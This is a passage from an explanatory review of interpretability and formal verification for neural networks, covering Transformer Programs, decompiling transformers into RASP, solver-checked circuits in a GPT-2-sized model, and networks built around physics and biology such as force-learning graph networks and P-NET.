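| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | yes: 19 + 22 = 31 |
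| Addition with place hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | yes: 9 + 99 = 107 |

(The final figure for listing by frequency comes from the network before conversion to code, on a test set with more ties.)

The original counting program had a perfect test score but failed on seven 4s in a row, answering 6 instead of 7 at every position. Reading the code showed that the program counted the seven 4s correctly but that its list of possible answers stopped at 6, because no training example had 7 as an answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with higher counts and retrained the network from five random starts. All five networks then answered correctly on every sequence of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

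The code showed why the failure happened and suggested a fix, but Lee and colleagues got their proof by running the discrete networks on all 335,922 inputs. This method works for any network with so few possible inputs, whether or not the network is readable. The solver was slower than running every input. On double counting, it took about 100 minutes to check all six-value inputs and had not finished the seven-value inputs after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 seven-value inputs instead.

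The diagnosis from the code was also incomplete. Another counting network, trained before the fix, failed on 42 inputs. The highest count was six in 36 of those inputs, and the network's list of answers already included 6.

Longer programs are harder to diagnose. The program that lists symbols by frequency has 2,145 lines and 96 learned components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1 but answers 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong second symbol to a head that correctly counts four 4s. Without that head's contribution, 3 scores 15.89 and 4 scores 15.80. The head's count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program picks 4. Anyone can repeat this arithmetic, but it explains only one symbol of one answer, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the program's overall method.

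Training can also fail to produce a good discrete network. In one addition run, the network got 90.5% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but code extracted at that point got only 14.2% right, and the network finished training at 56.1%. On double counting, all five runs exceeded 99.8% during training, but only one finished at 100%, and the worst fell to 32%. Sorting was also unreliable. Of five networks trained in the same way, only the one in the table was error-free, and it came after about 30 retraining attempts.

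Friedman and colleagues blame the training method more than the architecture, because a person can write a correct Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks. These programs can be large, though. The one Lee and colleagues wrote for listing by frequency uses a lookup table whose size is roughly the sequence length raised to the power of the vocabulary size.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

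In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) leave the architecture and training unchanged and look for a program afterwards. They use a version of RASP with softmax attention and arbitrary matrices, so that it can express what a trained transformer does.

The translation gives a separate variable to each route that information can take through the attention heads. It is exact if layer normalisation can rescale by a fixed number instead of one that depends on the input. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent token became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer one became 16,201,616 lines.

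Next, the method removes the parts that have little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining MLPs and matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query". Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the transformer make the same predictions throughout at least 90% of sampled inputs.

Both transformers for finding the most frequent token shrank to the same three lines. The program attends equally to everything so far, which gives each token's share of the input, then turns the shares into scores and picks the highest. Other programs were also short:

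- To copy a sequence without repeats, the program first records at each position which token came before it. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and outputs the token there. When copying 7, 3, 9, for instance, it follows 7 with 3 because 3 is the token that came after 7.
- To check brackets nested at most four deep, the program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is only one start marker, so its share shows how much one bracket is worth. Another opening bracket is allowed only if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the marker's.

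Success depended strongly on whether a transformer generalised to longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had linked such generalisation to whether a short RASP program exists for the task. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. The table covers the network that generalised best on each task. Formal languages are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row".

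| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 yes | 8 |
| Algorithmic | 3 no | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 yes | 9 |
| Formal language | 3 no | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, copying with repeats, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

Part of this difference comes from the test. The program had to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if a transformer failed beyond 50 tokens, the program had to reproduce its errors. Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage of simplification using only inputs of up to 50 tokens, on six networks that were almost perfect at those lengths but failed on longer inputs. Three of the six could now be simplified, but the others still could not, so at least some networks that fail to generalise seem to lack a short program even where they give the right answers.

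Networks that generalise cannot always be decompiled. Five networks generalised to longer formal-language strings but could not be decompiled because they relied on the exact form of layer normalisation. One of the five recognised brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Results also varied with the random initialisation. On copying sequences in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two networks could be decompiled although neither generalised.

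For the most-frequent-token task, a reader can see why the three-line program works at any length, since the most frequent token always has the largest share. But this doesn't prove that the transformer is correct, because simplification replaced an exact translation with one that only has to agree with it on 90% of a sample. The 16-million-line version matches the transformer much more closely but is too long for anyone to read.

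Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They think such a model may contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found attention heads in real language models that work like the copying program. They have not yet tried to extract any of these programs.

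## Transformers rebuilt so that a solver can check them

A program extracted from a transformer may disagree with it on untested inputs. A solver could search for such disagreements, but it needs an exact formula for the network, and solvers handle several parts of an ordinary transformer badly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced those parts in a model the size of GPT-2 Small and proved four claims about a small circuit inside it.

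### What a solver decides

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a formula made of equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values of the variables that make it true. It returns such values, proves that none exist, or gives up. To check a claim about a network, one combines the network's formula with the negation of the claim. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is no solution, the claim is true.

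A solver treats a ReLU, y = max(0, x), as two cases, "either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0". To check the claim that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.5, the solver searches each case for a y above 1. It finds none in the second case, but x = 1.2 gives y = 1.2 in the first, so the claim is false. Each case is easy to check because it is linear, but n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made it feasible to check larger networks with a solver that handles the linear part first and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

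Four parts of a standard transformer are not piecewise linear:

- Softmax uses exponentials and division.
- Layer normalisation divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation, which involves a square root.
- GELU, the activation in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies x by the probability that a normally distributed number is below x.
- Attention multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values. All of these depend on the input, so the solver faces products of unknowns.

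An algorithm can settle any statement about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, though it may take extremely long. When exponentials are included, a 1996 theorem gives such an algorithm only if a conjecture in number theory is true. In practice, solvers can enclose an exponential between straight-line pieces and add more pieces where the fit is too loose, as Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) do in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, prove that for an idealised class of transformers, no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given kind of output. They also identify practical settings in which an algorithm can decide this.

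### How far bounds get on ordinary attention

Verifiers that compute bounds can handle softmax and products, but the bounds are often loose. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. At q = 1 and k = 0, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives the true value, 0. The smaller of the two is always at least as tight as either, but it isn't linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) writes it as q − max(0, q − k), so that existing methods for ReLUs apply. This tightened the results on most of 1,400 tests, all on small text sentiment classifiers.

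*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one step exactly: finding the lowest possible weighted average of fixed values, given a range for each attention score. The average is always lowest when the scores on the smallest values are at the top of their ranges and the rest are at the bottom, so for K tokens only K + 1 combinations need checking. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20% to 78% at one setting. At the same setting with all ten digits, the share was still only 1.2%.

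No method that uses only the separate score ranges can do better. Yet in a synthetic test, the share of cases with a proof fell from 18% for 4 tokens to 0.7% for 16 and zero for 32 or more. A better method for this step would have to use information about how the scores vary together, which the ranges leave out.

### Parts that a solver can handle

Sparsemax is a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. It subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.3 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

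Replacing softmax with sparsemax removes the exponentials but leaves the products. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) encoded a one-layer sparsemax transformer exactly. The model predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, and does so roughly as accurately as the softmax version. Even when only the last of ten time steps could vary, solving took an average of nearly four minutes per input with the paper's best settings, and some inputs in a later test took over an hour.

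LeakyReLU replaces GELU. It leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two linear cases.

Replacing the standard deviation in layer normalisation with a fixed number makes the operation linear, so it can be merged into the next weight matrix. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every normalisation at once broke the models, so the researchers removed the normalisations one by one. The final losses were 0.01 to 0.07 higher than those of copies fine-tuned for just as long with normalisation.

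Removing normalisation also makes one common kind of explanation exact. Researchers often estimate how much an attention head directly adds to a token's score by treating the last normalisation as fixed. These estimates were off by about half the true effect on average in the original GPT-2 Small, but had no error in the version without normalisation.

But GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 on a broader collection of text, compared with 2.5 for a normal copy. The average was so high because of a few sequences on which the model seems to have been extremely overconfident. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why the last normalisation, just before the output scores, is the hardest to remove. It stops the size of the final hidden state from affecting the scores. Without it, doubling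 the state doubles the gaps between scores, which lowers the loss whenever the right token already has the highest score, so training keeps inflating the scores. They added a penalty that keeps the size of the state near a fixed value. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a loss of 2.65 on the same collection.

The last substitute, a program head, replaces the product of queries and keys with a short symbolic rule about tokens and positions, much like a "select" in RASP. This rule determines which positions the head attends to. Once the prompt is known, the attention pattern is fixed, and the rest of the head is linear.

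*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of heads in ordinary language models, then tested how well the programs could replace those heads. Replacing the best-matched quarter of heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16% on average across three models. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because many of the programs mostly attend to the first token, and in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. In GPT-2, the best program for a head was one written for a different head 96% of the time.

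### Four properties of a circuit

Somani requires exact agreement, but only on a narrow decision. In the quote-closing task, which OpenAI's sparse models also performed, the only question is whether the single or the double mark gets the higher score. Let D be the declared domain, here a finite list of prompts, and let P be a reference program that gives the right mark. The circuit C keeps some of the model's connections, called edges, and sets the contributions of the others to zero. C(x) is the mark it prefers for prompt x. The four properties are:

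- **Agreement:** C(x) = P(x) for every x in D.
- **Invariance:** C(x) = C(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a way declared irrelevant, such as the content of the string.
- **Necessity:** for every edge in the circuit, there is at least one x in D for which deleting that edge changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** for every x in D, the choice stays the same if each number in the final hidden state changes by up to ε.

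Invariance follows from agreement if the irrelevant differences never change P's answer. Necessity is also a weak requirement, since one prompt per edge is enough to meet it and another circuit may still be smaller.

Robustness has a simple formula when no normalisation follows the final hidden state r. The score of token t is then uₜ·r + bₜ, where uₜ is a list of weights and bₜ a constant. The lead m of the chosen token y over the other token t is

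m = (u_y − uₜ)·r + b_y − bₜ.

The most harmful change moves each entry of r by ε in whichever direction shrinks the lead. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u_y − uₜ. The choice is therefore safe exactly when ε is below the radius

ρ = m / (sum of |u_y − uₜ|).

For example, let r = (1, 0.5), with weights (3, 1) for the double mark, (1, 2) for the single mark and no constants. The scores are 3.5 and 2, so the lead is 1.5. The weights differ by (2, −1), whose absolute values sum to 3, so the radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Moving each entry by 0.5 in the worst direction gives r = (0.5, 1), where both scores are 2.5. If each entry moves by less than 0.5, the double mark stays ahead.

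### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani first trained a small transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks, closing quotation marks and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. A solver proved all four properties for a three-edge quote circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit, using ε = 0.01.

These models used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation. When Somani trained the same design again, the verifier could not determine whether the model was robust on 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even at ε = 0.001. It found no counterexample, but its proof covered only one linear piece of BandNorm, and a small change could move the calculation to another. A model without normalisation passed at every ε tested.

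Each substitution also shortened the formula. The solver's input had about 113,000 statements per edge with BandNorm, 66,000 without normalisation, and 31,000 after programs also replaced the attention patterns.

### What the substitutions cost at GPT-2 scale

Somani then trained models of GPT-2 Small's size on web text.

| Model | Loss | Change from standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.134 | – |
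| Sparsemax | 3.197 | +0.063 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | +0.063 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 | +0.184 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalisation removed afterwards | 3.206 | +0.072 |

LeakyReLU did not reduce performance on this text, but on Wikipedia articles it raised perplexity from 55.7 to 57.2. Removing normalisation after training raised the loss by only 0.009, but this took 5,000 extra training steps. The true increase may be larger, because no copy with normalisation was trained for equally long. In Baroni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 Small without normalisation had a slightly lower loss than the original model, but its loss was 0.067 higher than that of a copy that kept normalisation and had the same extra training.

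### Looking for an exact circuit

Somani first looked for circuits already present in the model without normalisation. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts, tested it once on new prompts, and then added the new prompts to the set for the next round.

| Prompts used to choose | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
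| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit was exact, but it had 340 edges and used all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. Both tasks use the same underlying algorithm, which finds an opening mark and copies its type, so the difference in circuit size must come from how this model spreads the two behaviours over its parts.

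After these failures, Somani built a circuit instead of looking for one. The declared domain became all 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single and half with double quotation marks. Somani turned two attention heads from the quote circuit, head 11 in layer 7 and head 0 in layer 9, into program heads.

### How training can route around a program

Installing a program usually damages performance a little. Further training is the natural remedy, but it can leave the program in the model with no effect on any answer, because training rewards the right output however the model produces it. Suppose the right mark's lead is f(x) + g·h(x), where h is the program head's contribution, g is its strength and f is everything else. If training can change f, it can make f sufficient to produce the right answer without h.

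Somani observed this even in the small model, where ordinary training restored the behaviour but made the program unnecessary. Training that penalised the model for working without the program moved the job to a different head. A stricter version worked once Somani had also replaced that head with a program. In the large model, similar methods eventually gave the right answers on every prompt, but deleting both program heads changed none of the answers.

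Before any of this training, the large model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both original heads deleted, so much of the alternative route already existed. The extra training only extended it to the other 24 prompts.

The solution was to freeze every parameter outside the program heads, so that training can change only g and h in the formula above. Deleting the program heads then leaves f(x) as it was before training, so training cannot have created a new bypass. This holds for every input, not just those in the domain, because it follows from which parameters are trained. The existing backup remains, and the model still gives 1,256 correct answers with the heads deleted.

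Before this calibration, the model with program heads made 23 errors. Adjusting only the strengths of the two heads, one number each, corrected them all. Somani kept a version that also retrained the heads' value and output weights because its perplexity was slightly lower, at 25.6. The model's perplexity was 24.7 before the programs were added, so adding them raised the loss by about 0.04.

### What the solver adds to running 1,280 prompts

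The final circuit has three edges. Token embeddings feed the first MLP layer, which feeds the program head in layer 7, which feeds the output scores. The other program head was unnecessary. OpenAI's weight-sparse quote circuit has a similar overall structure. Somani proved agreement and invariance on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one edge changed the answer on 640 of them. The smallest robustness radius was 0.0151, above the target of 0.01.

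The solver had nothing to search for in this proof, because each prompt fixes the program's attention pattern and the sign of every LeakyReLU input. The circuit then reduces to two exact fractions, and the larger one determines the output. The whole check took 67 seconds, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic. An earlier version that gave the solver the circuit in one piece took about eight minutes just to write the formula for a single prompt.

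Anyone could therefore check agreement on a list of 1,280 prompts by running the circuit on each, as Somani acknowledges. The same is true of invariance and necessity. Exact fractions remove doubts about rounding in the proof, but only measurements connect the proof to the floating-point model that people would run.

No list of runs can establish robustness, because it covers infinitely many changes to the hidden state. But one division per prompt, using the formula for the radius, is enough to check it. The changes are also made after the circuit has run, so the result gives no guarantee for a prompt with a different word in it. Hadad and colleagues let the input itself vary continuously, which makes a verifier much harder to replace, but their circuits come from small image classifiers.

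A side experiment shows more clearly what a solver is for. Somani fitted a small ReLU network to the behaviour of a quote circuit from one of OpenAI's sparse models, then proposed a short program as an explanation. The program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token sequence on which they differed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program output a double mark and the circuit a single one. This domain was also finite, so running every sequence would have found the error too, but a solver would have an advantage on domains too large to list.

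### What the proof leaves unverified

The proof describes a circuit that Somani constructed and does not show that the original model closed quotation marks this way. Even in the finished model, the backup route can answer 98% of the prompts without the program heads, and nobody has verified how that route works. The proof also covers only the two quotation mark tokens, so the full model could score some other token higher than both.

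There is also no evidence that the result holds for other prompts, because Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, calibrate them and verify the result. The claim fails on a short synthetic input that a solver found outside the domain.

A proof may still be able to cover a larger domain. The first MLP layer processes each position separately, and in this circuit its only input at each position is the embedding there. If the program's rule is simple enough, a proof could therefore check each combination of token and position once, instead of each whole prompt, and cover far more prompts than anyone could run.

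The method may also need fewer substitutions than Somani made. The final circuit contains no sparsemax, since a program sets the positions its only attention head attends to, and the proof does not need to encode the frozen heads outside the circuit. Somani suggests the method might therefore work on models trained with ordinary softmax, which would avoid most of the loss in the table, but has not tested this. The bracket task also still has no constructed circuit at this scale.

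## Networks built around known physics and biology

Somani's proofs compare a circuit with a program that a person wrote. In the natural sciences, part of a network may represent something outside the network, such as the force between two particles. A scientist can then compare that part with a known law or a measurement. The comparison covers only the cases someone has measured, so it is weaker than a proof over a declared domain. But it can test whether the part represents what it is named after, which algebra on the weights cannot do.

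### Why the messages have to be forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict how particles accelerate. A graph network works in three steps:

1. For each pair of particles, a message network reads their properties, such as mass, charge and position, and outputs a list of numbers called a message.
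2. The messages that a particle receives are added together.
3. A node network turns this total and the particle's own properties into an acceleration.

Newton's second law has the same form. The forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. But the training data contain only accelerations, so training does not require the network's messages to be forces.

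Cranmer and colleagues argue that if the messages are short enough, each must nevertheless be a linear transformation of a force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and every mass is 1. When a particle has one neighbour, the node network has to turn one message into one force. With several neighbours, it has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces. It must therefore give the same result whether it acts on the summed messages or acts on each message and adds the results, which makes it a linear function of the messages. If a message also has as many numbers as a force has components (two in a plane, three in space), one can invert this function to recover each message from its force.

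For example, suppose the message for a force (x, y) is (x + y, x − y). The forces (3, 1) and (1, −2) give the messages (4, 2) and (−1, 3), which add up to (3, 5). Half the sum and half the difference of 3 and 5 are 4 and −1, the correct net force. A nonlinear message would fail. If the message for a force along a line were its cube, forces of 1 and 2 would give a total of 9. The node network would need to take cube roots to get the right answer for a single force, but the cube root of 9 is about 2.1 and the net force is 3.

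The argument fails if messages can be longer. A message for a force f could contain the two numbers f + g and g, where g is any function. Subtracting the total of the g values from the total of the f + g values gives the net force, so the predictions are perfect even though neither number needs to resemble the force.

This is an identifiability argument, meaning it shows how far the data and the architecture together determine what a part of the network represents. No trained network predicts perfectly, so experiments have to show whether the conclusion holds approximately.

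### How often the network yields the right law

Cranmer and colleagues simulated systems of four or eight particles under six force laws, in two and three dimensions. They compared a standard network, which used 100 numbers in each message, with a "bottleneck" network, which used only two or three. Two other versions kept the 100 numbers but added a training penalty for using them. One used an L1 penalty, which pushes the numbers towards zero, and the other used a KL penalty, which pushes them towards random noise.

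They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a simple and accurate formula, to the message component that varied most. The table covers four of the laws in both dimensions. R² is the share of the variation in the messages that a linear function of the true force accounts for.

| Type of message | R² | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
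| L1 penalty | 0.98–1.00 in six cases, below 0.01 in the two with electric charges | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 |

For a gravity-like force in three dimensions, the search on a bottleneck network found

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) · m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes, r is the distance and m₂ is the neighbour's mass. This is the correct law, seen along one tilted direction. The receiving particle's mass is missing, so the message is the force divided by that mass. The argument allows this, because the linear transformation can differ from one receiving particle to another.

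A network could predict accurately even when its messages did not represent forces. For charged particles in three dimensions, the L1 network predicted accelerations slightly better than the bottleneck network, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces. The L1 penalty did little to reduce accuracy, since the L1 networks had lower errors than the standard ones in 8 of 12 simulations.

Splitting the problem also made the search feasible. If two functions each have a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to consider when searching for both together, but only two billion formulas when searching for them separately. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search directly on data from six particles, it found only formulas that fitted badly.

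Cranmer and colleagues also predicted how dense the matter is around a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. They had no known law to compare with the terms of the formula they extracted from the network. The formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training, the network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the withheld clumps, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula is therefore more useful than the network for unfamiliar cases, but it is not a faithful explanation of the network, because the two behave differently.

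### Weighing dust particles in two ways

The true forces are rarely known in real experiments. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues found another way to test a network's parts in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025). A dusty plasma is a gas of ions and electrons containing charged specks of dust. The researchers levitated plastic-like microparticles in argon and recorded their positions 200 times a second. Ions streaming past each particle leave a wake beneath it, so two particles at different heights can push on each other with unequal force.

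The model adds up three terms to predict each particle's horizontal acceleration, and each term has its own network:

- The interaction network reads the distance between two particles, their heights and an indicator of their sizes.
- The environment network reads one particle's position and size indicator.
- The drag network supplies a coefficient for each particle, which the model multiplies by the particle's velocity.

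Yu and colleagues point out that the networks need different inputs, because otherwise nobody could tell the three terms apart. If the environment network received the positions of all the particles, for instance, it could model the interaction forces itself.

Even with different inputs, the particles have to move around enough for the terms to have distinguishable effects. If identical particles attract each other like springs and their common centre stays still, the total pull on each particle is proportional to its distance from the centre, exactly as in a bowl-shaped trap. We then cannot tell from the data whether the particles or the environment caused the pull.

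The model accounted for over 99% of the variation in acceleration on data held back from training. This shows that the total is right, but errors in two terms could cancel each other out. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each particle's mass twice, from different networks.

The interaction network outputs force divided by the mass of the particle being pushed. Two particles at the same height push each other equally hard, so the ratio of the network's outputs for them gives the ratio of their masses, which was 2.6 for one pair. Fitting a standard formula for electric repulsion in a plasma to all the pairs gives every particle's mass and charge. The second calculation uses the drag coefficient to find a particle's diameter, then uses the diameter and the density of the material to find its mass. The two sets of masses agreed closely and were consistent with the particle sizes seen under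 a microscope.

The two calculations are not completely independent, because the networks were trained together on the same recordings. The interaction fit also can't determine the overall scale, since dividing every mass by 4 and every charge by 2 leaves the fit unchanged. Yu and colleagues set the scale using the manufacturer's average mass. The strongest evidence is therefore that the two calculations agree on the particles' relative masses.

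In a further test on a simulation with known forces, the method recovered the masses well and the charges to within 5–10%. But it estimated the screening length (the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion) at about 0.5 mm, when the true value was 0.8 mm. The network's forces were accurate to within 10%, but the formula fitted to them leaves out the ion wake, which caused the error in the screening length. Even an accurate force curve can therefore yield a misleading physical quantity.

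These checks matter because the results contradicted a common theory, which predicts that charge grows as mass to the power 1/3. In the five experiments, the exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. In the simulation, where the true exponent was 1/3, the method returned 0.31, so it probably did not create the discrepancy. Yu and colleagues cannot yet explain the discrepancy. Their results cover horizontal forces only, and the model can infer interactions only at separations below 1.2 mm.

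### Units named after genes and pathways

Some neural networks in biology also take their structure from science, but that structure constrains their parts much less. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-NET, which uses a tumour's genetic changes to predict whether a prostate cancer is primary or metastatic. Units in one layer stand for genes, and units in later layers stand for pathways, which are groups of genes involved in a process such as cell division. The connections follow Reactome, a database of pathways.

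The architecture guarantees that a pathway unit responds only to genes with a route to it in the database, but it doesn't determine what the unit computes from them. Training never compares the unit's output with the activity of the real pathway, so the unit's name may be as misleading as a concept unit's.

P-NET achieved an AUC of 0.93 on data from 1,013 tumours. The researchers used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method, to give each unit an importance score. Several top-scoring genes were already known to drive prostate cancer, but MDM4 was less expected. When the researchers disabled MDM4 in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly. This is a test outside the network, but it covers only one gene and none of the pathway units. Extra copies of MDM4 were also much more common in the resistant tumours, so simply counting them could have suggested the same experiment.

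### Importance scores that reflect the wiring

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but many importance scores changed. In two layers, the published network's top unit ranked only second in the retrained networks. In DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, correlations between the scores from two runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. When several inputs carry similar information, different runs can rely on different inputs, as with correlated features in simpler models.

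Two control experiments tested whether the scores depended on the wiring:

- In one, the researchers altered the data so that every gene predicted the answer perfectly. All genes were then equally informative, so any consistent difference between units had to come from the connections.
- In the other, they shuffled the answers among the patients, which left nothing real to learn.

Some units consistently scored higher than others in both experiments. Scores from the shuffled answers had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from the real data. Units reachable from more of the network tended to score higher. P-NET already adjusts scores for the number of direct connections, but this did not remove the effect of longer routes.

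Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs and subtracting the scores obtained with shuffled answers. After this correction, AR, a gene central to prostate cancer, still scored highly, as did MDM4, but the score for TP53 became negative. They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The correction lowered the correlations between scores for different cancers from a range of 0.55 to 0.83 to a range of −0.02 to 0.47.

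The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, because different cancers can share real causes. TP53 is an established driver of metastatic prostate cancer, so a negative score is not a reason to dismiss it. The controls are still valuable, but of 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had repeated training runs and only one had a comparison with shuffled labels.

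In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested the biological knowledge more directly by replacing the real pathways with equally sparse random groupings. Across 15 models, the random versions predicted at least as well as the originals, and significantly better in three. They also found similar genes. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 top-ranked features were already known to be tumour-related when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were random. Rediscovering known disease genes is therefore poor evidence that the pathway units represent the pathways they are named after.

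### Replies from P-NET's developers

Members of the group behind P-NET have since rebuilt it in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They found that its pathway scores were more stable across runs than those of a randomly connected network, but its gene scores were still much less stable than those of simpler models such as random forests.

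They interpret the stable pathway scores as a sign that the connections are biologically relevant, but stability alone can't establish this, since Esser-Skala and Fortelny got reproducible scores even from shuffled answers. A version that Glettig and colleagues trained to predict TP53 mutations provides better evidence, because its top genes and most of its top pathways have well-known links to TP53. However, one of the top three units in the first pathway layer was "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", a process best known from communication between nerve cells.

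In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested P-NET on simulated data in which they knew which gene distinguished the groups. They randomly split patients from a real tumour dataset into two groups and changed how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When its predictions were close to chance, the ranking meant little. P-NET also missed strong effects if the mutation was extremely rare.

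A separate simulation included groups of genes that differed only in how they varied together. P-NET could detect these groups, but it relied on them less when other genes carried an easier signal. A gene with a low score may therefore still carry information. These simulations support P-NET's gene rankings under suitable conditions, but they don't test what the pathway units represent, because the signals were planted in genes.

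### A network whose units have measured counterparts

Biological structure can support a stronger check if each unit corresponds to something researchers can measure. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models part of a fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types. The model's wiring was fixed to match the connections between real neurons, as mapped by electron microscopy. Only 734 parameters remained to be learned, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds.

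The researchers trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. They then compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more when light brightens and others when it dims. Across the ten best versions, the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. These versions also correctly identified two well-known types of motion-detecting neuron.

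This study has no identifiability argument like the one for forces. The 50 models reached different parameter values, so success at the task does not determine how each neuron works. But the recordings can show that a model is wrong about a particular neuron, and untested predictions deserve more confidence when the models agree on them.

The researchers also tested which constraints mattered. With the real wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well but predicted the direction of motion poorly. When trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. The detailed wiring therefore contributed information, unlike the pathways that Caranzano and colleagues could replace with random groupings. A comparable test of P-NET would measure pathway activity in tumours and compare it with the outputs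 of the units named after those pathways.
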